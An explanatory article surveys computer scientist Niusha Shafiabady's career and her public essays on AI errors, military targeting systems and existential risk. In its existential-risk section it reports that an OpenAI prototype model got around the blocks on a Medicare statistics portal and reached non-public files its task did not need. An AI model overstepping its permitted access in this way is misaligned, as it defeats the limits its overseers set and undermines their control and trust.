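# Niusha Shafiabady's public writing on the risks and benefits of AI

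## Who Niusha Shafiabady is and where she writes

Niusha Shafiabady is a computer scientist in Sydney and a professor at Australian Catholic University (ACU). Her field is computational intelligence, which uses methods such as neural networks and evolutionary search to find patterns or good solutions from data or by trial, without hand-written rules for each case. Since 2024 she has also written about artificial intelligence for general readers, in The Conversation and on the websites of Australian security and foreign-policy institutes. She argues that AI systems make errors because of how people build and train them, that fluent output leads people to trust these systems too much, and that governments should impose enforceable rules on AI companies. In 2025 she answered yes when The Conversation asked whether AI poses an existential risk. A 2026 article is about short TikTok dramas made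 with generative AI.

She took all her degrees in Tehran. Stannard's profile of her in ACU's magazine, *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, lists an honours degree in software engineering from Tehran University, a master's in mechatronics (mechanical, electronic and computer engineering combined) and a doctorate in electrical engineering, control and systems. The doctorate is from the Science and Research Branch of Azad University, according to her author page on The Conversation, *Niusha Shafiabady*. Control engineers work out how to bring a machine or industrial plant to a desired state by measuring and correcting, and much of that work is optimisation, the subject of her best-known invention. She later worked at the University of Nottingham, which also awarded her a postgraduate certificate in teaching, and came to Australia in 2018.

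Shafiabady became an associate professor at the Sydney campus of Charles Darwin University, according to her staff page there, Charles Darwin University's *Associate Prof Niusha Shafi Abady*. She moved to Australian Catholic University (ACU) during 2024. Charles Darwin University was still offering her to journalists as an expert that January, and a paper from December gives ACU as her address. She kept an adjunct post at Charles Darwin University for a time, according to Health Translation Queensland's *Niusha Safiabady*. Her current staff page, Australian Catholic University's *Professor Niusha Shafiabady*, lists her as head of the IT discipline and director of the Women in AI for Social Good lab. Such pages are good evidence of her posts but weaker evidence of her standing in the field, because academics usually supply the text themselves. Nearly all of hers include the phrase "internationally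 recognised expert".

In the interview with Stannard, she said her motivation is "to demystify AI". She wants the people who use these systems every day to understand them, not only academics and the IT industry. She also recalled that as a student she wrote her code from scratch, because "there was no toolbox". Charles Darwin University's *Discussion paper misses mark on taking AI threats seriously, expert* (2024) contains her January 2024 press comment on an Australian government discussion paper. In it, she complained that many so-called AI experts have only learnt to run toolboxes that large firms distribute, and she doubted that they know how to avoid bias in the systems they make. She thinks the first thing to ask about an AI system is who develops it and how.

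### Her algorithm, her software and her papers

An optimisation algorithm searches a set of possible solutions for an *x* that makes some function *f*(*x*) as small or as large as possible. For example, *x* might be a set of positions for traffic cameras and *f*(*x*) the length of road they leave uncovered. Checking every option soon becomes impractical, since ten cameras and a hundred possible sites already allow about 17 trillion arrangements.

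Many algorithms therefore sample, starting from a handful of random arrangements. They score each one, use the better ones to produce new candidates, and repeat until the scores stop improving. Evolutionary methods produce candidates by combining and mutating the best solutions so far, swarm methods by moving each candidate towards the best that the group has found, and physics-based methods by using a rule borrowed from a natural process such as gravity. These methods usually find a good answer in reasonable time, but cannot guarantee the best one.

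Shafiabady devised an algorithm during her doctorate. She told Stannard that the idea went back to a science lesson at age eight about how sound travels through air, which suggests a physics-based method. The Conversation describes the algorithm as "European patented" and says it bears her name. Australian Catholic University also calls it patented, while Charles Darwin University mentions only "a computational optimisation algorithm". Her authorship is well attested, but none of these pages gives a patent number, the rule by which the algorithm generates new candidates, or a comparison with rival methods. A patent would show that examiners found the algorithm new and inventive, but not that it outperforms the alternatives. European patent law also excludes mathematical methods as such unless they serve a technical purpose.

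Charles Darwin University describes her prediction software, Ai-Labz, as a "simple Computational Intelligence predictive analysis tool". Such software fits a model to past records with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether each borrower repaid, and the user then applies the model to a new case. According to The Conversation, Shafiabady has built decision systems for about a dozen problems, including loan repayment, pipeline failures, floods, oil prices and the rehabilitation of detainees. The page does not include error rates or identify which of these systems ran on Ai-Labz. She was a finalist for a South Australian women-in-innovation award in 2020 for Ai-Labz. At ACU she has since added a second tool, for secure questions and answers with an AI system.

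Her academic papers are mostly applied work of the same kind. The page *Niusha Shafiabady* in a computer science bibliography lists at least 11 from 2009 to 2025. In 2013 she published on neural networks that classify pipeline defects, in 2020 on identifying frailty in aged-care residents from their administrative records, and in 2023 on predicting cybersickness, the nausea that virtual reality can cause. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, are about methods for explaining why a graph neural network, which works on linked data, gave a particular answer.

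*Automated diagnosis of respiratory diseases from lung ultrasound videos ensuring XAI*, a 2024 study by Abian, Raiaan and colleagues, is an example of how such a system is built. The team wanted to help radiologists tell apart conditions such as COVID-19, influenza and pneumonia. This is difficult with ultrasound because the pictures are grainy and signs of disease can appear and vanish as the patient breathes. The team cleaned up the video frames, increased the variety of examples and kept the frames in order. It then built a hybrid model around a time-distributed convolutional neural network. A convolutional network detects visual patterns such as edges and textures, and "time-distributed" means the same network examines each frame in turn, so the model can use changes over time as well as single pictures.

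The videos from which such a model learns are its training data. Each comes with a label, the correct diagnosis. The model makes a guess, the training procedure measures how far the guess is from the label, and it adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the error. After many rounds the model fits its examples well, but it may have done so by memorising them. Researchers therefore hold back part of the collection as test data, which the model never sees during training. Test accuracy is the share of those held-back examples that it classifies correctly:

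accuracy = correct classifications ÷ all test examples

The trade publication HospiMedica gives the study's main result in its headline, *AI Diagnoses Lung Diseases from Ultrasound Videos with 96.57% Accuracy*. At that rate, about 34 of every 1,000 test videos would get the wrong label. The figure alone doesn't show how useful the model would be in a clinic. If nine in ten test videos showed healthy lungs, a model that labelled every video "healthy" would be 90 per cent accurate but useless. The score would also be too high if videos of one patient, or altered copies of one video, were in both the training and the test data. Nor does the figure separate missed pneumonias from false alarms, which are usually less serious.

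The model also produces heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced its decision. They are the "XAI", or explainable AI, in the paper's title. A doctor can use them to see whether the model relied on the lung or on an irrelevant mark at the edge of the picture, though a sensible-looking heatmap doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right.

Training data also limit what a model can recognise. In a Charles Darwin University news item (2025), Shafiabady said that the model could learn to identify tuberculosis, asthma, cancer and other diseases with appropriate data. Without such data, a classifier of this type has no label for tuberculosis and will give a tuberculosis patient one of its existing labels.

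Stannard credits Ai-Labz with recently developing an AI system that reliably diagnoses lung diseases from scans. If Stannard means this study, the credit is too narrow, because researchers at United International University in Bangladesh led the work and Shafiabady is the sixth of eight authors.

### How her articles reach readers

The Conversation, which published the best known of her articles, is a nonprofit news organisation. It began in Melbourne in 2011 and has since set up teams in the United States, Britain, France, Africa and elsewhere, according to Policy Commons' *The Conversation*. Academics write the articles and professional journalists edit them for a general audience, as Technical.ly's *Author Archives* also describes. The site publishes a statement of the author's employer, funding and relevant interests beside each article, which is useful here because Shafiabady both comments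 on AI and has developed AI software. An editor checks that each article is clear and supports its claims, but the articles are not peer reviewed as the lung study was.

Other outlets may republish the articles for free under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the source and leave the text unaltered, and they often do. In June 2024 the South African technology site Stuff (2024) ran Shafiabady's article on the built-in problems of AI within about a day of its first publication. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, an October 2025 panel by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), reached India through a news agency, and the copy in the magazine The Week is dated a day after the Australian one. The New Daily republished her article on the TikTok dramas as *Unethical brain rot* (2026).

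The Australian site Open Forum published five items by Shafiabady between May 2024 and April 2026, under titles such as "AI goes to war" and "The rotten fruit of AI slop". All five match pieces she had first published elsewhere, so counting them separately would overstate her output.

Not counting the copies, she has eleven articles on AI for general readers. Three are in The Conversation, and three are in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank. Her author page there is The Strategist's *Niusha Shafiabady*. The Lowy Institute's *Niusha Shafiabady* lists three more in The Interpreter, a foreign-policy site. The other two are in Australian Outlook, the commentary site of the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

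- May 2024, The Strategist: *Before applying AI to war, we should consider its limitations*
- June 2024, The Conversation: *AI is not a magic wand*
- July 2024, The Strategist: *Prepare for AI-supercharged hacking*
- April 2025, The Strategist's *How to spot AI influence in Australia's election campaign* (2025)
- October 2025, The Conversation: *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in which hers is one of five answers
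- By 1 February 2026, Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why AI Sounds Like It Thinks And Why That Confusion Matters*
- 5 February 2026, Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Guardrails Collapse*, on the chatbot Grok
- By March 2026, The Interpreter: *America first, ethics second*, on President Trump's executive order on AI
- By March 2026, The Interpreter: *AI didn't fire you. The board did*
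- By March 2026, The Interpreter: *What to ask when choosing a career in the age of AI*
- April 2026, The Conversation: *Unethical brain rot*

An aggregator's listing, *Niusha Shafiabady*, dates the first of these to 17 May 2024 and the last to 1 April 2026, or about one article every two months. Eight of the eleven are on sites about security or foreign policy, so the typical reader of her work on AI is interested in those subjects. The count excludes an article on "electrostates", countries that draw influence from clean energy as others have from oil.

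Several of the pieces are practical guides. In the election article, she tells voters to check suspected deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or videos) for odd lighting and poor lip-syncing, and suspected bots for generic usernames and repetitive posts. She also lists legitimate uses of AI, such as chatbots that help people register to vote. Advice on visual flaws becomes outdated quickly as generators improve, and she limited hers to methods that still worked in 2025. In the careers article for the Lowy Institute, she expects hands-on trades and heavily regulated professions to automate more slowly than purely digital work, because robots still struggle in unpredictable surroundings and regulators punish mistakes.

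The article on why AI sounds as if it thinks comes closest to her aim of demystifying the technology. She argues that language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People evolved to take coherent speech as a sign of a mind, so they credit these systems with an understanding they lack. She sees a danger that hospitals, courts and public offices will defer to the output and nobody will answer for the errors.

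Her description of the mechanism fits the first stage of training. Developers then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers and on automatic checks of solutions to mathematical and programming problems, so "the most plausible continuation of text" is an incomplete account of what a finished system produces. The training method alone also does not show that a model has no understanding. That would require showing that a system cannot form some working representation of what a text is about by learning to predict text, and researchers disagree on this. The warning about responsibility does not depend on whether the software understands anything, because a hospital that acts on a wrong diagnosis has to account for it in either case.

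## The 2024 articles on why AI systems make errors, in civilian use and in war

Shafiabady published two articles in 2024 on why AI systems make errors. "AI is not a magic wand", from June, gives her general account and deals mostly with civilian tools. The May article applies much of that account to war.

The June article, which Stuff republished, opens with three failures from the news. Google's AI Overview recommended eating rocks, a chatbot run by New York City encouraged illegal conduct, and a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested poisonous recipes. Shafiabady advises matching expectations to what a system can do, which depends largely on how its makers built it. She then describes four problems and gives an example of each. These problems mainly affect predictors, which assign a label or a number to each case, but the three failures came from systems that generate text. The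 advice about rocks came from a satirical article, and it is hard to see which of her remedies would have prevented it.

### Situations missing from the training data

Her first example is a hypothetical military plane with an AI autopilot. An adversary creates obstacles unlike anything in the training data, and the autopilot cannot "see" them, which could be catastrophic. The only remedy she offers is to train the system for every circumstance its developers know of, which she concedes can be "an insurmountable task".

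Researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability of each kind of case, and lists three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as with the new obstacles. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as when an epidemic raises the share of patients who are ill. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes.

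Training on more situations helps with the ones that developers foresee, but an adversary will look for others. A second safeguard is to have the autopilot hand control to a pilot whenever its confidence drops, but this only works if its confidence falls when its accuracy does. Livingstone (2026) gives a counterexample in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, carried by Air Force Times. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. The general who described the case attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

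### Unbalanced data and biased records

Shafiabady writes that bias usually comes from unbalanced data, with too many examples of one outcome and too few of another. She gives the example of a system that predicts who will commit a crime. If most of the records are of people from group A, she argues, the system will make group A look more criminal than group B. She proposes balancing the data set, perhaps with synthetic (computer-generated) examples.

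Her definition is about outcomes, but her example is about groups. Balancing works fairly well for outcomes. As with the lung videos, a model can score well by favouring the common outcome, and giving rare cases more weight makes it less likely to do so. With groups, a shortage of records makes the estimate for group B less certain, so it could be too high or too low. More records would make the estimate more reliable, but only if they are accurate.

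Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and that 10% of the people in each group commit one offence each. Police record 60% of the offences in group A and 20% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders in police records | 60 | 20 |
| Rate the model learns | 6% | 2% |

The groups are already the same size, so there is nothing to balance, yet the model rates people in group A as three times as likely to offend. Adding another 1,000 people from group B, recorded in the same way, gives 40 recorded offenders among 2,000 people, which is still 2%. Synthetic records that imitate the real ones would also leave the rate at 2%.

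Dividing each count by its recording rate gives the true number, since 60 ÷ 0.6 and 20 ÷ 0.2 both equal 100, but the developer has to know the recording rates, and the crime records do not contain them. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) explains more generally that correcting biased data requires either knowing how the measurement is biased or making an explicit assumption about it. Shafiabady mentions that synthetic data can have built-in checks against bias, but whoever writes those checks needs the same knowledge. A recent simulation of policing in Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), still treats recorded crimes as all crimes and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, and it lists both as limitations.

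### Outdated data and online training

The third problem is that a system trained once, or "offline", goes out of date. In Shafiabady's example, a model forecasts a city's daily temperature from past readings, but its forecasts get steadily worse after a severe climatic event disrupts the usual pattern. Her remedy is online training, in which the model keeps learning from new readings while in use. Citing chaos theory, she warns that such a system "may get out of control" because most AI systems are sensitive to initial conditions.

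In mathematics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow so fast that long-range prediction fails. The weather is a standard example. Neural networks do have some sensitivity of this kind, since training starts from random numbers and two runs can produce different models. The runs often reach similar test accuracy all the same, and chaos is not the usual explanation for what goes wrong in online training. Researchers more often name three other causes:

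- **Forgetting.** Adjusting a network to new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. After a long mild spell, the forecaster may handle heatwaves worse than before.
- **Poisoned data.** Anyone who can tamper with the incoming readings can steer the model.
- **Feedback loops.** The model's output affects which data it receives next.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of a feedback loop. In their model, one officer patrols either area A or area B each day, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes on record in each. Any crime the officer discovers goes into the record. If *n* is the number of recorded crimes in an area and *λ* is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the probability that the next new record comes from A is

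*n*_A *λ*_A ÷ (*n*_A *λ*_A + *n*_B *λ*_B)

If the crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, and both areas start with equal records, the next record comes from B with a probability of about 52%. Each record from B makes another visit to B more likely, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. The proof assumes that the officer records crime accurately, so the loop can start without prejudice. Reports from residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. Adjusting the counts for how heavily police patrol each area can prevent it if the model's simple assumptions hold.

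A temperature forecaster has no such loop, because forecasts do not change the weather. Shafiabady's example is therefore one of the safer uses of online training, while the crime predictor from her section on bias is one of the riskier ones. The three causes also suggest more practical precautions than chaos theory does. Developers can mix old data into each update, check where new data come from, and test every new version on a fixed set of cases before it replaces the old one.

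### Labels that do not fit the task

Her last example is a tool that sorts people into "tall" and "short". If developers label a person of 170 cm as tall, she asks, what should the system return for someone of 169.5 cm? She suggests adding a "medium" label, but this creates a second boundary. With cut-offs at 165 and 175 cm, for instance, half a centimetre can still change a person's class at either height.

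Predicting the height itself avoids the problem. If a model predicts 169.5 cm for one person and 170 cm for another, users can see that the two are nearly the same height and set a cut-off to suit their purpose. This works only where there is a quantity to measure. When specialists disagree on a medical diagnosis, developers can instead keep each specialist's label and train the model to predict how their opinions are divided. Shafiabady's other suggestion, involving a subject expert in data collection, is useful in both cases because a layperson may not know which measurements matter.

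### A soldier-detector and the 95% question

In *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (The Strategist, 2024), Shafiabady explains how developers would build a system to find enemy soldiers. They show it many videos of soldiers, along with other information such as the time of day. The system learns to associate soldiers with uniforms, long objects such as rifles, ways of moving, and positions relative to other things in the scene. Training and testing otherwise work as they did for the lung model.

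Shafiabady writes that in civilian work, a good AI expert might reach 95% test accuracy and a mediocre one 70% with the same training data. She asks whether even 95% is good enough for life-or-death decisions. A military system might mistake civilians for soldiers because they wear a similar khaki, or because digging a drainage ditch looks like digging a trench.

The answer depends partly on how many of the people in view are soldiers, which she does not discuss. As an illustration that is not from her article, suppose 100 out of 10,000 people are soldiers, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both soldiers and civilians. It would flag 95 of the 100 soldiers and 495 of the 9,900 civilians.

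share of flagged people who are soldiers = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five in every six people the detector flags are civilians, although its accuracy is still 95%. If half of the 10,000 were soldiers, it would flag 4,750 soldiers and 250 civilians, and 95% of its flags would be right. A test set with equal numbers of soldiers and civilians would therefore overstate how reliable the detector's flags are in a town. For nine in ten flags to be right when only 1% of people are soldiers, the detector could flag only about one civilian in 940, instead of one in 20. A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors, but a human reviewer who watches the same video may also mistake a civilian in a khaki shirt for a soldier.

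Field results for military systems have been well below 95%. Livingstone cites Pentagon data from 2024 on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone and satellite imagery. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since then.

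*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a possible case of the mistake Shafiabady feared. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, so if the men were civilians, the error was the decision to treat it as hostile. A test of how well the software detects vehicles would not have measured that error. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of strikes Maven assisted is secret, so the rise in deaths cannot be attributed to the software.

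### Enemies who adapt, and records that do not

Shafiabady also argues that an enemy tries to confuse the system, which rarely happens in civilian use. The enemy adapts too, so a feature the AI learned in peacetime may disappear after a few weeks of fighting. Evidence from Ukraine supports her. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective against targets in the open.

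Retraining can help a system keep up with an enemy's changes, but it needs new footage, which may be scarce. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. Played as video, 800,000 frames would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, depending on the frame rate. This comparison is only a rough guide, because well-chosen stills can be more varied than continuous film.

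Outdated data can also lead to deadly errors, even if the enemy changes nothing. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Some analysts had noticed the school's walls and playground, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military.

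In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that sources said the fault was human. Albergotti adds that software comparing old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, might have caught the error. The later Bloomberg account also names compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In both accounts, the outdated information was in a database, not in a model's training data, so someone updating the record would have corrected it, but online training would not have.

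### Lavender and the Political Declaration

Shafiabady wrote the article about six weeks after *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that Israel was using an AI system of that name to choose people in Gaza as targets. She mentions the system only briefly, as a reason for urgency. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Lavender combines phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and ranks people by that score. Unlike her soldier-detector, the system they describe does not look for uniforms or rifles.

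Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people and had an error rate of 10%. If that rate applies to the people it marked, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. It can't be compared with the 5% in the soldier calculation, which is a share of all civilians, not of those flagged. Shafiabady's point about labels also applies here, because someone had to decide what counts as a militant and how high a score makes a person a target. The Israeli military says the system only advises and humans make the decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) contrasts this with Abraham's finding that some human reviews took as little as 20 seconds.

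On regulation, she notes that the United States had started with a declaration, which Australia had joined, but that the world was far from any international agreement. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* says that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. It is not legally binding and sets no minimum accuracy. The United States launched it in February 2023, and 47 countries had endorsed it by the time Vergun wrote *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

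Her assessment still holds. Pandey (2026) reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that only 35 of 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain signed a separate non-binding declaration on military AI. The United States and China both declined. Some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

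### Single-task predictors and general-purpose models

Both articles describe systems that do one job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers train the general-purpose models of 2026 on a broad mixture of text, code and images, so fewer situations are unfamiliar to them. The University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence's limited 'intelligence'* (2026) attributes much of their apparent brilliance to this breadth and to external tools such as calculators. That account now understates their ability, since the strongest models also solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Shafiabady's rule that a system will probably fail on something new fits a system built to detect soldiers much better than it fits these models.

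Distribution shift can still cause errors, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists new dialects, laws, software tools and hostile prompts among the possible changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested the effect of a change in users. They trained small language models on prompts from one period, region or type of user, then had them answer prompts from another. A separate AI system compared each answer with that of a model trained on matching data and judged which was better.

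The mismatched models lost 73% of these contests on average. Two equally good models would each lose up to half, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The prompts dated from 2023 and 2024 and the models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the result applies best to specialised systems such as a company's customer-service bot.

Her point about biased records still applies to larger models, because they have no better way to detect which crimes the police missed. Outdated knowledge is now easier to fix, since a model with web search can find today's temperature without retraining. Fixed labels matter less, because a general-purpose model can describe someone as being of borderline height, though the people who rate its answers during training face borderline cases of their own.

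A single test score is also less informative about a general-purpose model, which may receive new kinds of requests every week. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares checking such a model to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed classifier.

Military systems now combine both types. The Maven Smart System, the targeting platform Palantir built for the Pentagon, uses image recognition together with Anthropic's language model Claude. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Livingstone reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that debates should name the particular system. Shafiabady's 95% question suits the image recognition, but to test the language model, an evaluator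 would also have to check whether its summaries leave out important facts, such as a school on the site.

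## The 2025 answer that AI poses an existential threat, and the rules she asks for

In October 2025 The Conversation asked five Australian experts whether AI poses an existential risk (Snoswell et al., 2025). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Shafiabady and Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI at Torrens University Australia, said yes, and the other three said no. The article's introduction cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for early work on neural networks, who puts the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Each expert's answer is under 250 words, which leaves little room for supporting argument.

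Shafiabady's case has four steps:

1. Today's systems are narrow AI, limited to particular tasks. General AI, able to do the full range of human intellectual work, does not exist yet.
2. The leading models are rapidly gaining general-purpose capabilities.
3. This makes misuse on a large scale more likely, and more capable systems can also erode human control.
4. Researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century at about 5%, which is small but "not negligible".

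In 2025, the word "narrow" already poorly described chatbots that could translate, write code and explain a tax form. It is out of date in late 2026, when the leading models carry out long tasks on their own and solve open problems in mathematics. This helps her argument, which depends on the second step.

She does not explain the third step, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A general model can help with more kinds of crime than a specialised tool can, and a company may offer it to millions of people. A system that can plan and use computers may also be harder to control, because it may find a way around a restriction that its developers thought sufficient.

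An OpenAI model did this on 18 June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), it was researching public spending on medicines when it got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached non-public files, although its task did not require this. The model was a prototype still in training, and OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that is checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The harm was slight, and ministers said that the files held no personal details and that the data have since become public.

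Such incidents, including cyberattacks and engineered diseases, could kill millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. To show that AI poses an existential threat, Shafiabady would need to describe how misuse or loss of control could become impossible to recover from. She relies instead on what experts, governments and companies have said.

### The evidence she cites

The warning from "hundreds of leading experts" is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that many people who know the technology well take the risk seriously, but it contains no probability, date, mechanism or supporting argument.

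Her 5% matches a figure from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave different respondents different versions of the question.

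| Respondents estimated the probability of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

The median estimate for loss of control was twice as high as the one for AI advances in general, although loss of control is only one way those advances could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance of fully automating every occupation at 2116, though the two are nearly the same thing. People who build AI systems have no special training in forecasting how those systems will affect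 society, and those who answered may be more or less worried than those who did not.

Shafiabady reports the median correctly, although "extinction-level" obscures that the question also covered disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Half the respondents gave 5% or less. The mean is about three times as high because a minority gave much larger figures.

Her claim that the risk deserves attention would hold even if the survey's estimate were far too high. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and if the true chance were a hundred times smaller, the expected loss would still be 4 million. The exact number matters more for deciding how much to give up to reduce the risk, such as years of delay to useful medical research, and she does not discuss that trade-off.

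Her other two pieces of evidence are about catastrophe in a broader sense. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including Australia and China, and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but they did not mention extinction. She is also right that AI companies track specific hazards. In 2025 OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Twelve companies published safety frameworks that year, but implementation was mixed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), part of an international scientific assessment of AI safety. A company that tracks a hazard considers it plausible enough to measure, but that is far from predicting human extinction.

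A newer survey covered smaller disasters that could happen sooner. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech questioned 272 AI experts from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). They used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their estimates. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

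The experts thought that, if nobody acts, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures cannot be compared with Shafiabady's 5%, because a single severe hurricane can cost US$100 billion. When the experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5, which is more relevant to her case. This is still the opinion of people recruited as experts on AI risk, but it suggests that they, like her, consider much of the danger preventable.

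### The replies, and what 2026 has overtaken

Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, called current systems "stochastic parrots", meaning they recombine patterns in text without understanding it. He thought their foundation was incompatible with reasoned thought and their progress was incremental. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist at the University of Melbourne, saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI was coming soon. He argued that language models lack a reliable capacity for logical, factual and conceptual understanding, and so cannot act as humans can. Both acknowledged that a future breakthrough might change this.

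Progress in 2026 has made these claims about ability out of date. A system that proves new theorems can reason in the sense that matters for its effects on the world, even if it still makes basic mistakes elsewhere. Whether it understands what it does is a separate philosophical question. The OpenAI model got into the Medicare portal whether or not it understood what Medicare is, so Coghlan's inference from "cannot understand" to "cannot act" no longer holds.

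In February 2026, four months after calling AI an existential threat, Shafiabady described the idea that AI systems can think, feel or become conscious as "a powerful illusion". The two views are consistent because a system's actions could be dangerous even if it experiences nothing.

Sarah Vivienne Bentley of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued that people write the code, fund the development and regulate the results, so any threat appears to be "human, not machine". Snoswell likewise traced all AI risks to human choices and asked for better leaders, institutions and governance. Their point usefully corrects talk of AI as something that, as Bentley put it, arrived from outer space. But it is about who is responsible, and the question was how large the risk is. People also design, fund and control nuclear weapons, yet few would conclude that these pose no threat to civilisation.

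The Medicare case fits both accounts. OpenAI's staff chose to train a model with access to the internet, and the company took months to report what happened, but nobody seems to have chosen the break-in itself. Better decisions by people, including planning for a model that ignores its limits, would have reduced the risk.

Shafiabady shares more of this view than her "yes" suggests. On 24 November 2025, seven weeks after the panel, the Lowy Institute's *The Interpreter* published her article "AI didn't fire you. The board did", with the caption "Layoffs are not dictated by algorithms; they are chosen by executives". Her concern about hospitals and courts that defer to software is also about human responsibility. She can hold people responsible for AI and still think their choices could lead to an existential catastrophe.

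Coghlan's other objection was that talk of superintelligence distracts from climate change and from present harms such as biased automated decisions, job losses and copyright infringement. Whether it does depends on how governments divide their attention, and in Australia they have so far taken up both kinds of problem. The parliamentary committee that examined AI in 2026 made recommendations on copyright and workplaces as well as safety. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, argued that policy should cover both familiar consumer harms and frontier risks, without letting either crowd out the other. He conceded that spending on frontier risks is harder to justify, because by the time the evidence is undeniable it may be too late to get ahead of them. Shafiabady's "we must act now" relies on the same reasoning. That reasoning could justify action against almost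 any imagined danger, so it needs some evidence that the danger is real, and incidents like the one in June are a modest start.

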